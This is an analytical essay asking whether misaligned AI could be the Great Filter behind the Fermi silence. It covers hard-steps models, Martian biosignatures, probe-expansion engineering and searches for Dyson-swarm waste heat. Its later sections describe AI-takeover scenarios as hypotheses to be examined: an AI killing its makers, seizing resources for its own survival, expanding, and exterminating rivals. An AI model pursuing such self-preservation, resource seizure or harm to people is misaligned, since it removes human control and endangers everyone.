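# The Great Filter and whether misaligned AI could explain the silence of the sky

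## Hanson's argument and the evidence from the history of life

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely improbable that a given piece of dead matter leads to a lasting civilization that spreads visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the idea in an essay he wrote in 1996 and revised in 1998. Astronomers see no sign of any other civilization, on Earth or in the sky. Writers call this the Fermi paradox or the Great Silence (here, the Fermi silence). From this, Hanson inferred that at least one step between lifeless chemistry and expansion across the stars must be far harder than it looks. He then asked whether humanity has already taken the hard steps or still has some ahead.

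One candidate for a filter step still ahead of us is misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers and which can displace them. If most civilizations build such a system before they can leave their planet and do not survive it, that might be why none has reached us. How plausible this is depends partly on how large the filter is and how much of it lies in the past. Evidence on both points comes from the history of life on Earth and, more recently, from mudstone on Mars.

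### From Fermi's question to a filter

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "where is everybody?" over lunch in 1950, and Michael Hart and Frank Tipler later turned the question into an argument. As *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it, even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. Any species able to travel between stars has therefore had ample time to get here.

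The Drake equation, a separate approach, gives a rough estimate of how many civilizations in the galaxy we might detect. It multiplies the number of suitable planets by the fractions that develop life, intelligence and technology, and accounts for how long technological life lasts. Optimistic values give many civilizations. Most people who search for alien signals are not troubled that they have found none, because they have searched so little of the sky. That reasonably explains the lack of signals, but it is a weaker reply to Hanson's argument, which is about expansion.

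Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, draws his premise from biology and economics. Life on Earth has filled every niche it could reach, and a few individuals are enough to fill a new one. A civilization will therefore expand even if nearly everyone stays home, as long as it lets a minority leave. Hanson estimates a better than one in a thousand chance that, within a million years, our descendants will be spreading outward at close to the speed of light. He expects such colonists to change what they occupy, for instance by surrounding stars with solar collectors or taking planets apart. Once they have spread too far for any single disaster to destroy them all, only another expansion of the same kind should stop them.

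Hanson allows that a strong enough central government could forbid expansion. But this would explain an empty sky only if nearly every civilization ended up with such a government and kept it, and he knows of no reason to expect that.

Against the premise stands one data point. There are about a billion trillion stars in our past light cone (all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now), and nothing among them looks rebuilt. Physicists explain the stars and galaxies they see quite well as dead matter. So somewhere on the path from dead matter to expansion nearly everything fails. Hanson lists nine steps on that path and adds that the list is incomplete:

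1. a suitable star system, with organic chemistry
2. a molecule that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with large brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. a colonization explosion

If the main improbable steps come before the eighth, the filter is early and we have been very lucky. If they come after it, the filter is late. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026), a review from an astronomy symposium, explains what each case implies for astronomers. An early filter means that life is rare but that whatever gets past the filter should go on to flourish. A late filter means that many planets have life, and perhaps many have technology, but none has technology that lasts and spreads. Hanson therefore argues that the easier it was for life to get this far, the worse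 our prospects are.

In an appendix, Hanson estimates the filter's size by adding up, over the whole past light cone, the chance that an expansion began in each region early enough to have reached us by now. None has, so the total cannot be much more than one. Spread over about 10^22 stars, that limits the chance per star to roughly 10^-22. He then shows how ordinary-looking obstacles could produce such a number. He supposes nine hard biological steps, plus one for getting the right planet around the right star and one for humanity not destroying itself soon. If each of the eleven cuts the odds by a factor of one hundred on average, together they cut them by a factor of 10^22.

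The same arithmetic counts against any explanation that relies on a single catastrophe. Hanson thinks it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological collapse. Even that would account for only six of the twenty-two powers of ten, leaving sixteen to explain. A disaster that ended ninety-nine civilizations in a hundred would account for two.

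### Hard steps and five locks

The biological half of the argument goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed a coincidence in 1983. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun's stable life is about 10 billion years. Carter assumed that evolution and the burning of a star have nothing to do with each other, so there is no obvious reason for the two times to lie within a factor of two. He concluded that the typical time for intelligent observers to evolve is much longer than the Sun's life. If it were much shorter, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth, and if it happened to match the Sun's life, that would be a fluke. If it is much longer, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do tend to produce them late, because most of the chance accumulates late.

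Carter proposed that a small number of hard steps caused the delay. A hard step is an evolutionary transition that occurs by trial and error and is expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable. He suggested that there were one or two, and his candidates were the genetic code and the last advance in the human brain.

Hanson illustrates how such steps behave using the example of a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks in sequence by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten digits on each dial. The burglar nearly always fails. The last column below covers only the rare cases in which the burglar opens all five locks within the hour.

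| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time when all five open (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |

The easy locks take about their usual time. The fourth and fifth locks each take an average of 0.24 hours, although one is ten times harder than the other, and the average time left at the end is also 0.24 hours. The two hard locks take the same time because the sample includes only burglars who finished in time, which excludes any who needed ten hours for the fourth lock.

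Suppose step *i* succeeds at a constant small rate *f_i*. Over a period much shorter than the expected time 1/*f_i*, the step is about equally likely to succeed in any brief interval of a given length. The joint probability density for the durations of *n* such steps is then the product of their rates, whatever the durations are. Every way of dividing up the available time is therefore equally likely, so all the hard steps have the same average length. The chance of finishing by time *t* is that constant density multiplied by the volume of all the divisions that fit into *t*, which is *t^n*/*n*!, so the chance grows as *t^n*. Doubling the time doubles the chance if there is one hard step and multiplies it by thirty-two if there are five. With more steps, success tends to come later in the window, leaving an average fraction of 1/(*n*+1) of it unused.

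The rule also shows that Hanson's calculation is somewhat loose. He gets his factor of one hundred by comparing an expected time of 30 billion years per step with an actual time of 0.3 billion. Nine such factors would give a chance of 10^-18. But the steps can divide the available time in any way, so the chance that all nine happen within 3 billion years is much higher, at (3/30)^9/9!, or about 3 × 10^-15. Expected times of about 70 billion years per step would bring the chance down to 10^-18. The difference doesn't affect his argument, but the 30 billion years is only a round number.

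From the fossil record, Hanson estimated in 1998 that roughly 0.5 billion years passed between the cooling of the Earth and the first evidence of life. Large complex cells took another 2.0 billion years, a marked quickening of evolution 0.8 billion more, and multicellular animals a further 0.5 billion, which left 0.6 billion years to the present. After adjusting for outside events such as the rise of oxygen, he estimated that there were seven to nine hard steps of about 0.3 billion years each. This implied that Earth would stay habitable for only about another 0.3 billion years. Mills and colleagues report that later climate models give complex life another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. By the 1/(*n*+1) rule, this suggests two to five hard steps, fewer than Hanson first thought and more than Carter did.

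So the timing carries some information about how many hard steps there were, but almost none about how hard they were. A step with an expected time of 30 billion years and one with an expected time of 30 trillion would leave the same spacing in the geological record, even though the second would account for a thousand times more of the filter. Steps that a planet passes or fails once, at the start, such as having the right orbit, leave no trace in the timing.

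Wilman and colleagues suggest, in a common argument, that the origin of life is unlikely to be the filter because life appeared soon after the Earth had oceans. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) restates Carter's answer that observers can find themselves only in histories where the early steps happened early enough, so the date reflects a selection effect and does not measure the rate at which life arises. Carter's answer seems right to me within the hard-steps model, since a first step of 0.4 or 0.5 billion years is about as long as a hard one should take.

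### Did life wait for the planet?

Carter dismissed fast but delayed evolution because he could think of no reason for the delay. Mills and colleagues, writing in *Science Advances* in 2025, think geology provides one. For most of its history, the Earth was unfit for the organisms that evolved late. The atmosphere held almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, about halfway through the planet's history, and complex cells and animals both need some. Humans need much more. The highest permanent settlements suggest a minimum of 53 to 59% of the present level, which the air reached reliably only about 400 million years ago. On this account, humans could have lived on Earth only during the last 9% of its history, and they evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed.

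The usual reason for calling a transition improbable is that it happened only once. Mills and colleagues take the five most popular candidates (the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*) and offer two other explanations for their apparent uniqueness:

- Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out without trace. Biologists long thought that a complex cell had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic organ, over a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same within the last 140 million years. Only three such species are known, and had they lived and died a billion years earlier nobody would have recognised them.
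- The first lineage to succeed may have shut out the rest, by filling the niche or by changing the environment. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began.

The paper does not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Its case is strongest for humans. It is weaker for animals, because the oxygen level they need is so uncertain that the atmosphere may have reached it hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. Oxygen cannot explain the origin of life.

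Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, grants that any one of these transitions may have waited for the right environmental conditions. But he objects that the major transitions are spaced roughly evenly, and that the typical gap is close to the billion years or so that remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Hard steps would produce that match, while a series of environmental delays would produce it only by coincidence. This supports hard steps, but only weakly, because there are only five candidates and some of the people who chose them had already made even spacing a condition for inclusion.

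Hanson's other objection is stronger. If every step up to humanity was likely, the sky should contain many civilizations like ours, and some of them should have expanded. Mills and colleagues accept that there should be many such civilizations, and predict that signs of technology will prove common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Hanson replies that, unless visible expansion is impossible, nearly the whole filter must then lie ahead, in one enormous step that civilizations either pass or fail. He also thinks any step still ahead must be of this kind, because a civilization at our stage should need far less than a million years to begin expanding, which is too short for a slow evolutionary search. War and misaligned AI would both be pass-or-fail steps, though either could still be a poor explanation for other reasons.

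The filter could still be early, consistent with the geological evidence, if the improbable step is a planet staying habitable. Wilman and colleagues describe one version of this idea, the "Gaian bottleneck", in which young planets may quickly lose their mild climates unless life takes hold in time to help regulate them, mainly through its effect on the carbon cycle. Most planets would then freeze or overheat before life could evolve very far. Astronomers could test this, because it implies that planets with a habitable surface but no life should be rare. No one knows whether the bottleneck is anywhere near narrow enough to account for the Great Filter.

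In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) try to explain why particular steps should be hard. They pick the genetic code and symbolic language, which is close to Carter's original pair. Their argument rests on a circularity. A genome is useless without the molecular machinery that reads it, and the genome itself specifies that machinery. The code *C* determines its interpreter *I*, so *I* = *f*(*C*), and the interpreter builds the organism that preserves the code, so *C* = *g*(*I*). Evolution has to find a pair that satisfies both equations at once, and improving either half alone may achieve nothing.

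They suggest that such a pair may sit at a saddle point, which attracts nearby paths from some directions and repels them in others, so only a narrow set of histories gets through. Lineages that miss it can settle into a stable existence that leads no further. Both thresholds lie behind us, so the proposal favours an early filter. However, it is a conjecture, and it includes no estimate of whether the path is narrow enough for the filter, which needs odds of something like one in 10^22.

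### What life on Mars would mean

Earth's record alone cannot show how hard the early steps were, so a second example of life would be very informative. In his 2008 essay "Where Are They?", the philosopher Nick Bostrom hoped that the search for one would fail. "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit," he wrote, because if life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, its origin could hardly be the improbable step. The filter would then have to lie later, possibly ahead of us.

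Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 40% chance that the filter lies at or before the first simple cells, 40% that it lies between those cells and us, and 20% that it is late. Finding microbes that arose independently on Mars would rule out the first possibility and raise the chance of a late filter from 20% to 33%. That would be bad news, but the filter would still probably lie at the evolution of complex cells, animals or intelligence. Fossils of complex animals would be worse, as Bostrom said, because they would rule out most of those steps too. If they cut the middle 40% to 10%, the chance of a late filter would rise to 67%.

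The argument holds only if life began independently on each planet. Hanson, writing just after a team had reported possible fossils in a Martian meteorite, saw that if life had begun on one planet and travelled to the other on a rock, we would learn little about how easily it begins. The meteorite proved that rocks do travel between planets.

The best current candidate for Martian life comes from NASA's Perseverance rover. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) describes mudstones that contain organic carbon together with tiny nodules and reaction fronts rich in iron minerals. On Earth, microbes often drive the reactions that form such minerals in cool sediments, but chemistry without life could also have produced the Martian ones. The rover drilled a core, "Sapphire Canyon", from one of these rocks, "Cheyava Falls". NASA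 calls the find a potential biosignature, meaning that it might have a biological origin but needs more study. The mission's project scientist, Katie Stack Morgan, considers a non-biological origin less likely after the team's analysis but does not rule it out (The Weather Network, *Potential signs of ancient life found in Mars rock sampled by Perseverance*).

A further result in June 2026 showed that the rover's laser instrument had identified large, complex carbon molecules in Cheyava Falls and a second mudstone nearby. Eos' *Perseverance Spots Organic Matter on Mars* reports this as confirmation of earlier detections of organic matter. Such carbon can form with or without life. Only samples brought back to Earth can settle the question, according to Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*. The survey *Comparing astrobiologists' confidence in extraterrestrial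 life claims* (2026) found specialists notably more persuaded by Cheyava Falls than by the other large claim of 2025, a possible sign of life on the distant planet K2-18 b.

Even if a returned sample showed that microbes once lived in Jezero Crater, Bostrom's argument would still lack its main premise, that life on Mars arose independently of life on Earth. Minerals and degraded carbon may preserve traces of a metabolism, but they do not show how an organism stored its genes or whether it shared an ancestor with life on Earth. To rule out shared ancestry, chemists would probably need molecules that differed from ours in some basic way, such as having a different set of building blocks, and these are unlikely to have lasted for billions of years. Without them, a Martian microbe would raise the probability of a late filter by much less than in the calculation above, which used invented numbers.

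## Why an expanding misaligned AI would be visible

Whether misaligned AI could be a late filter depends on what it would do after displacing its makers. Engineering estimates suggest that an AI whose goals led it to expand could fill its own galaxy and reach millions of others within a couple of billion years. Astronomers have looked for the heat such an expansion should give off and have found no convincing case.

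### Taking Mercury apart to launch probes

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) examines how hard it would be for a civilization slightly more advanced than ours to send probes to every galaxy within reach. It assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does and automate any task they can perform. The first assumption allows for AI and for self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from material at their destination. The second means that the size of a job is no obstacle, because machines can build more machines. Each probe carries an AI, and the plan doesn't require the AI's makers to be alive.

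The plan begins with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors that orbits a star and captures most of its light. The material comes from Mercury, where one square kilometre of solar panels powers the first mining. A tenth of the energy launches material into space, and the rest is used for processing or lost. Each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors, which beam power back to the mine and speed it up. Growth is therefore exponential, and Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four. If half the planet's mass is usable, it provides 3.9 kilograms for every square metre of a sphere around the Sun, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

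The part of each probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg base this on living things: an acorn can weigh a gram, and it builds an oak. As an upper limit they take 500 tonnes, from a cautious design of 1980. Electromagnetic guns in space launch the probes, so a probe needs fuel only to slow down. The relativistic rocket equation gives the cost, where *u* is the effective exhaust speed, *m*₀ the launch mass and *m*₁ the mass that arrives:

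Δ*v* = *c* tanh[(*u*/*c*) ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)]

A fission rocket's exhaust speed, *u*, is about 4% of the speed of light, *c*. To stop from 0.5*c*, the probe must start out a million times heavier than its payload and weigh about 31 tonnes. To stop from 0.8*c*, the ratio is the square of that, a trillion. The probe would then weigh 32 million tonnes, so faster probes need better rockets.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Solar output needed for all launches |
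|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column allows for losses in the collectors and launchers. It also includes spares, with two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest. With the 500-tonne payload, the launches would need between about 750 and 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still very little on a cosmic scale.

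Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as their weakest. At 0.99*c*, a grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit an unshielded probe with the energy of a grenade. They expect one probe in 31 to survive the longest trip. The chance of survival falls exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would leave one survivor in several hundred trillion. They also assume that a probe can fold to a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. At that width, 35 tonnes of uranium would form a rod about 18 kilometres long, so the heavier probes would probably need shielding that the calculation leaves out. Travel within a galaxy is much less sensitive to these details, because probes can go more slowly and in shorter hops.

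The same equations, run backwards, give the number of galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now. That number is 2.6 million if the probes left two billion years ago at 0.5*c*, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 0.99*c*. Such early starts are plausible because, by one estimate, three quarters of the Milky Way stars that might have planets with complex life are older than the Sun.

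Travel between galaxies makes the Fermi silence harder to explain. Suppose one galaxy in a thousand had produced an expanding civilization by two billion years ago. If none of them could cross between galaxies, we should not be surprised to find ours empty. But if their probes can travel at half the speed of light, about 2,600 of those civilizations could have reached us. Hanson had already included every star in our past light cone in his argument, assuming that colonists would travel at close to the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg show roughly how colonists might reach such speeds.

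Hanson argues that civilizations would expand because a minority would want to leave. Armstrong and Sandberg add that a civilization with no use for distant galaxies might still occupy them, to stop rebels or rivals from getting there first. An AI would have similar reasons to expand, since a competitor could threaten it and more matter and energy would help it achieve almost any large goal.

### Searches for waste heat

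The physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out in 1960 that a swarm has to get rid of the energy it collects, mostly as heat. A swarm at around 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, would glow in the mid-infrared. Dust warmed by starlight glows in the same range, which makes a swarm harder to identify.

In the newest and most careful search of galaxies so far, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies, using their brightness in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. Adding a Dyson swarm to the model did not improve the fit for any galaxy. To find out what they could have missed, the team added artificial swarm signals to the data and tried to recover them. In half of the elliptical galaxies, which contain little dust, they could detect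 a swarm that captured 4 to 5% of the starlight, but in spirals the swarm had to capture about 20%.

The method found 112 of the 129 artificial swarms that captured 25% of the starlight. If a fraction *f* of all galaxies had such swarms, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − *f*)^112. At 95% confidence, this limits *f* to less than 2.6%. The limit applies to swarms at 300 kelvin, the temperature of the artificial signals. Curtis and colleagues set no limit for swarms colder than 100 kelvin.

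A larger sample gives a tighter limit on weaker assumptions. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) used 19,617 galaxies observed by NASA's infrared satellite WISE. It concluded that at most 0.016% could be turning 21% or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at 300 kelvin. Curtis and colleagues object that this compares each galaxy's heat with the starlight of a typical galaxy like the Milky Way rather than with its own, so a faint galaxy could be turning a much larger share of its own starlight into heat. They also object that the sample leaves out galaxies with bright dust or active black holes, where waste heat is hardest to recognise, but Huang and colleagues found that putting those galaxies back hardly changed the limit.

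Older searches covered more galaxies but could detect only extreme cases:

- Chen and Garrett (2021), in *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources*, looked for galaxies with too little radio emission for their infrared brightness, since dust warmed by young stars usually comes with both. They found four, and kept two little-studied ones as possible hosts of a civilization.
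- In 2016 the astronomer Brian Lacki looked for galaxies hidden completely behind very cold screens. Curtis and colleagues report that he found none among about three million.
- Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, examined about 100,000 galaxies. None was turning more than 85% of its starlight into infrared, and only 50 were bright enough for the figure to exceed 50%. Those 50 included known galaxies that are simply very dusty.

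Searches of single stars have produced more candidates, most of which now look like mistakes. In 2024 Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, searched a sample of about five million stars within 1,000 light years and picked out seven red dwarfs with unexplained infrared light. Part IV of *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, July 2026) reported James Webb Space Telescope observations of two of them, candidates D and E. In both cases the infrared came from a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from the star, too close for the blurrier WISE images to separate the two.

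Four of the other five, all but F, have also shown signs of contamination. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of the stars with those of the infrared light and found strong evidence of a background source for B and C, and suggestive evidence for A. Earlier radio observations had traced G's infrared to an active galaxy. Part III of *Project Hephaistos* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) found that the seven stars and three later additions all look like normal red dwarfs, so nothing about the stars themselves explains the extra infrared.

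The 2024 team expected few chance alignments because it applied the estimated rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the relevant wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been detected only because a galaxy lay behind them. They think faint dusty galaxies could account for all seven candidates. A search that keeps the seven oddest stars out of five million will tend to pick up such coincidences. The same may apply to a second list of 54 candidate stars, published in 2024 by Contardo and Hogg, which *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) mentions.

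None of these surveys could rule out a civilization that used 1% of a spiral galaxy's light, but they do limit how common civilizations that fill their own galaxy and go no further can be. The fact that nobody has taken apart the solar system is stronger evidence against fast expansion between galaxies, because civilizations expanding that way could have reached us from millions of galaxies, while the surveys covered only thousands.

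### Two tests for a late filter

A late filter must stop almost every civilization that reaches our stage, since a single survivor could fill a galaxy. It must also leave nothing behind that expands visibly.

Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that any technological disaster meets the first condition. Some civilizations might spread through their own solar system before developing the most dangerous technologies, and would then be much harder to destroy. A civilization could also launch its first probes as little as a few decades after acquiring those technologies. Misaligned AI might still meet the condition if every civilization builds it early and none can control it.

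A misaligned AI that expands fails the second condition. Nuclear war leaves ruins, but an AI that kills its makers and then takes apart their planets has itself completed the last of Hanson's nine steps. From another galaxy, a Dyson swarm would look much the same whether or not its builders were biological. If such AIs had replaced many civilizations, we should see what they had built, or they should have reached Earth and prevented us from existing.

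Several people made this point within about two years. The researcher Katja Grace argued in a November 2010 blog post that if an AI from Earth is going to take over much of the reachable universe, no other civilization in our past light cone can have got that far, so the whole filter must lie behind us. Hanson wrote in a parenthesis that the coming disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". That remark prompted Gregory Lewis to set out the argument at more length in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (December 2012), where "UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which by then worked mainly on AI risk, commented on 23 December that such AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the filter, and added that his colleagues had always thought so.

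Bostrom's 2008 essay lists superintelligent AI with destructive goals among the disasters that might make up a late filter, although writers often credit him with the argument that an expanding misaligned AI would be visible.

The argument depends on the AI expanding in a way we could notice. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that a civilization could spread in secret with only slightly more effort. An AI that did so would also have had to leave Earth alone. The argument does not apply to an AI that stayed at home or shut itself down. These cases need separate treatment, as does the astronomer Michael Garrett's proposal that AI ends civilizations before they can spread.

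### What the silence implies about the risk from AI

Let *N* be the number of civilizations that reached advanced AI early enough, and close enough to us, that we would know about any expansion that followed. Let *p* be the chance that each then expands, whether under its makers' control or an AI's. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of an empty sky is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about *e*^(−*Np*). That is 37% when *Np* is one, 5% when it is three, and about one in 22,000 when it is ten. Since the sky looks empty, *Np* is probably no more than about three.

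If *N*, the number of such civilizations so far, is a million, *p* must be around one in a million or less, but if *N* is close to zero, *p* can be anything. Someone who thinks that AI has a 10% chance of displacing its makers, and that half of such AIs would expand, must accept a *p* of at least 5%. *N* is then unlikely to be more than about sixty, in a region that contains billions of galaxies, so that person should believe in an early filter.

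Lewis argues that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should see expanding AI as the main danger, because most civilizations at our stage must then fail in some other way. Conversely, someone who becomes more confident that expanding AI is the main danger should also become more confident that the filter lies behind us. A commenter on his post observed that a filter ahead of us would mean we face some unidentified threat far more likely to stop us than runaway AI.

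The reply is that this tells us little about our own risk unless we already think the filter is late. If life or intelligence is so rare that nobody else we could see has ever built an AI, the sky will be empty whether AI is harmless or almost always fatal. Lewis himself allows for this, writing that a planet might have a one in a googol (10^100) chance of producing intelligent life, while intelligent life has only a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI.

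For someone undecided about where the filter lies, the silence is moderate evidence against AI that usually expands. Suppose they give even odds to *N* being zero or a million and, independently, even odds to *p* being one half or one in ten million. An empty sky rules out the combination of a million civilizations and a high chance of expansion, and leaves the other three combinations about equally likely. The probability that *p* is high falls from 50% to 34%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out what our own existence may imply about *N* (the subject of the self-indication assumption), but they show the size of effect to expect. The silence isn't evidence that AI is safe, because *p* would also be low if AIs usually killed their makers and then stayed put.

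### Could it arrive before we saw it?

One objection in the discussion of Lewis's post was that a fast enough expansion would give almost no warning. If an expansion starts at distance *d* and moves at speed *v*, its first light reaches us after *d*/*c* and its probes after *d*/*v*, so the warning time is *d*(1/*v* − 1/*c*). For an expansion that starts a million light years away, the warning time is a million years at half the speed of light, but only about 10,000 years at 0.99*c*.

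If an AI began spreading at a given date, light from its expansion could have reached us by now from anywhere within a certain distance. Ignoring the expansion of space, its probes, travelling at speed *v*, would already have arrived from a fraction (*v*/*c*)^3 of that volume. This fraction is one eighth at half the speed of light and 97% at 0.99*c*. So if AIs spread at nearly the speed of light, almost all of those we could see would already have reached us, and we would not be here to see them. Any civilization that did exist would see an empty sky, however common expanding AIs were elsewhere.

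The researcher Carl Shulman replied that this doesn't explain why we exist so late. If intelligent life were common and expanded that fast, the first civilizations would have taken most of the available space long ago. Very few civilizations could then arise as late as ours and still see an empty sky, and the great majority of those that saw one would have lived much earlier in the universe's history. Shulman noted that it makes no difference whether we use the number of observers in our situation or their share of all observers, since fast expansion makes both small.

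The commenter who raised the objection accepted that the date of our appearance was a problem for it, but asked whether we really are late. We are late compared with most stars in the Milky Way that might have living planets. But the smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, and if planets around them can produce civilizations, we are extremely early. Hanson's later model of "grabby" civilizations starts from that possibility.

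## Hypotheses in which machines end civilizations or stay unseen

An AI that spread openly would be visible, so it cannot explain the silence of the sky. But an AI might perish with its makers, stay close to home, or spread and then go dormant. Any of these outcomes would leave the sky looking empty, provided nearly every civilization reached one of them.

### AI that leaves nothing behind

In the best-known proposal, a civilization develops its most dangerous technology, AI, while it still lives on one planet and a single disaster can end it. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, assumes that technological civilizations arise in the Milky Way and that all of them develop AI early on. AI improves quickly because the work is mostly computation. Settling other planets is slower because it takes large amounts of energy,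 new materials and ways to keep bodies healthy in space. He thinks humanity could be a few decades from superintelligence (AI far more capable than its makers), but many decades or even centuries from a self-sustaining settlement on another planet.

Garrett puts the resulting lifetime of a civilization, *L*, at 100 to 200 years and enters it in the Drake equation. The astronomical terms multiply to about 0.1 per year. He sets the combined chance that a suitable planet produces life, intelligence and technology at 0.1, which he calls highly optimistic. The number of civilizations in the galaxy at any one time is then about 0.01*L*, or one to two. Radio telescopes would very probably miss them because they cover only small patches of sky.

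Such a short lifetime would explain the lack of signals, but other parts of the silence are harder to explain. The lack of signals is also weak evidence that civilizations last such a short time. If they lasted 10,000 years, there would be about a hundred of them, or one for every billion or more stars, and radio searches would probably have missed those too.

The same equation makes the lack of expansion very hard to explain. A figure of 0.01*L* means one new civilization every hundred years, or about 50 million in the last five billion years. On Garrett's assumptions, every one of them had the chance to build advanced AI. If their fates were independent, our empty sky suggests that fewer than about one in 17 million led to a visible expansion, whether by the makers or by their machines, so the filter he proposes would have to stop nearly all of them. Garrett notes that biologists prefer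 values many orders of magnitude lower than his. If the true value is a million times lower, only about fifty such civilizations have appeared, and a near-perfect filter after them is not needed to explain the silence.

He recognizes the problem of visibility but does not solve it. He writes that machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy, then takes their absence as further evidence that something stops civilizations within a few centuries. But the hypothesis has to explain that absence. In one of his examples, a superintelligence kills its makers with an engineered virus, but the superintelligence would still exist afterwards. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises the same objection, that the activities of a machine culture should show up in searches for alien technology. A reader comments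 there that settling other planets would give little protection, because a superintelligence could get to them first.

War is the only event Garrett describes that would end both the makers and the machines. He expects rival groups to turn AI into weapons before it becomes superintelligent, and automated decisions could then escalate a conflict further than anyone intended. As long as machines depend on their makers to run power stations and chip factories, a nuclear war that killed the makers would stop the machines too.

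A war fought with AI-controlled weapons would leave an empty sky. But for this to explain the silence, nearly every civilization would have to fight such a war before building machines that can maintain themselves, and no survivors could ever rebuild. By Hanson's arithmetic, even if such wars ended most civilizations, they would account for only a small part of the filter. The AI also needs no goals of its own, so this scenario is closer to the older worry about nuclear war than to misaligned AI.

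*Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) proposes AI as the filter by ruling out other threats. Bailey, who heads a department at the US National Intelligence University, thinks a filter must strike too quickly for an intelligent species to adapt. He considers climate change too slow. Nuclear weapons are hard to build, and humanity has already lived with them for decades. AI spreads easily, and even its developers cannot fully explain what it does. He compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species and notes that the Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans arrived.

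Two ideas from Nick Bostrom support the comparison. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. These intermediate goals make the AI dangerous, but they also give it a reason to expand. Bailey accordingly imagines AIs moving through space and exterminating any biological rivals that reveal themselves. But it is hard to see why AIs seeking resources would have waited for a signal before dismantling the solar system.

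An AI that killed its makers and then stopped would avoid this difficulty. It might stop because it was unstable. For example, an AI that could rewrite its own code might set its measure of success to the maximum and stop pursuing anything else. Or it might have a small, finite goal and shut down after achieving it. The orthogonality thesis allows such goals, but it equally allows unlimited ones, and even an AI with a small goal might gather resources to protect what it had achieved. If only one in a thousand of these AIs had an unlimited goal, Garrett's optimistic figures would still imply 50,000 expanding AIs in our galaxy, any one of which could have filled it.

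This reply assumes that the AIs' fates are independent. If some general fact about machine minds made every sufficiently capable AI break down, AI would account for the whole silence, however many civilizations had built one. But no one has shown that such a fact exists. The AI would also have to stay competent long enough to kill its makers, yet break down before it could complete Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, which would take a few decades.

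### Machines that stay at home

Garrett has since suggested that civilizations may survive and simply become hard to detect. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, models a technology that improves exponentially at a rate *α*. Other civilizations can detect it only while its level lies between *K*_min and *K*_max, so the period of visibility is

*τ* = (1/*α*) ln(*K*_max/*K*_min)

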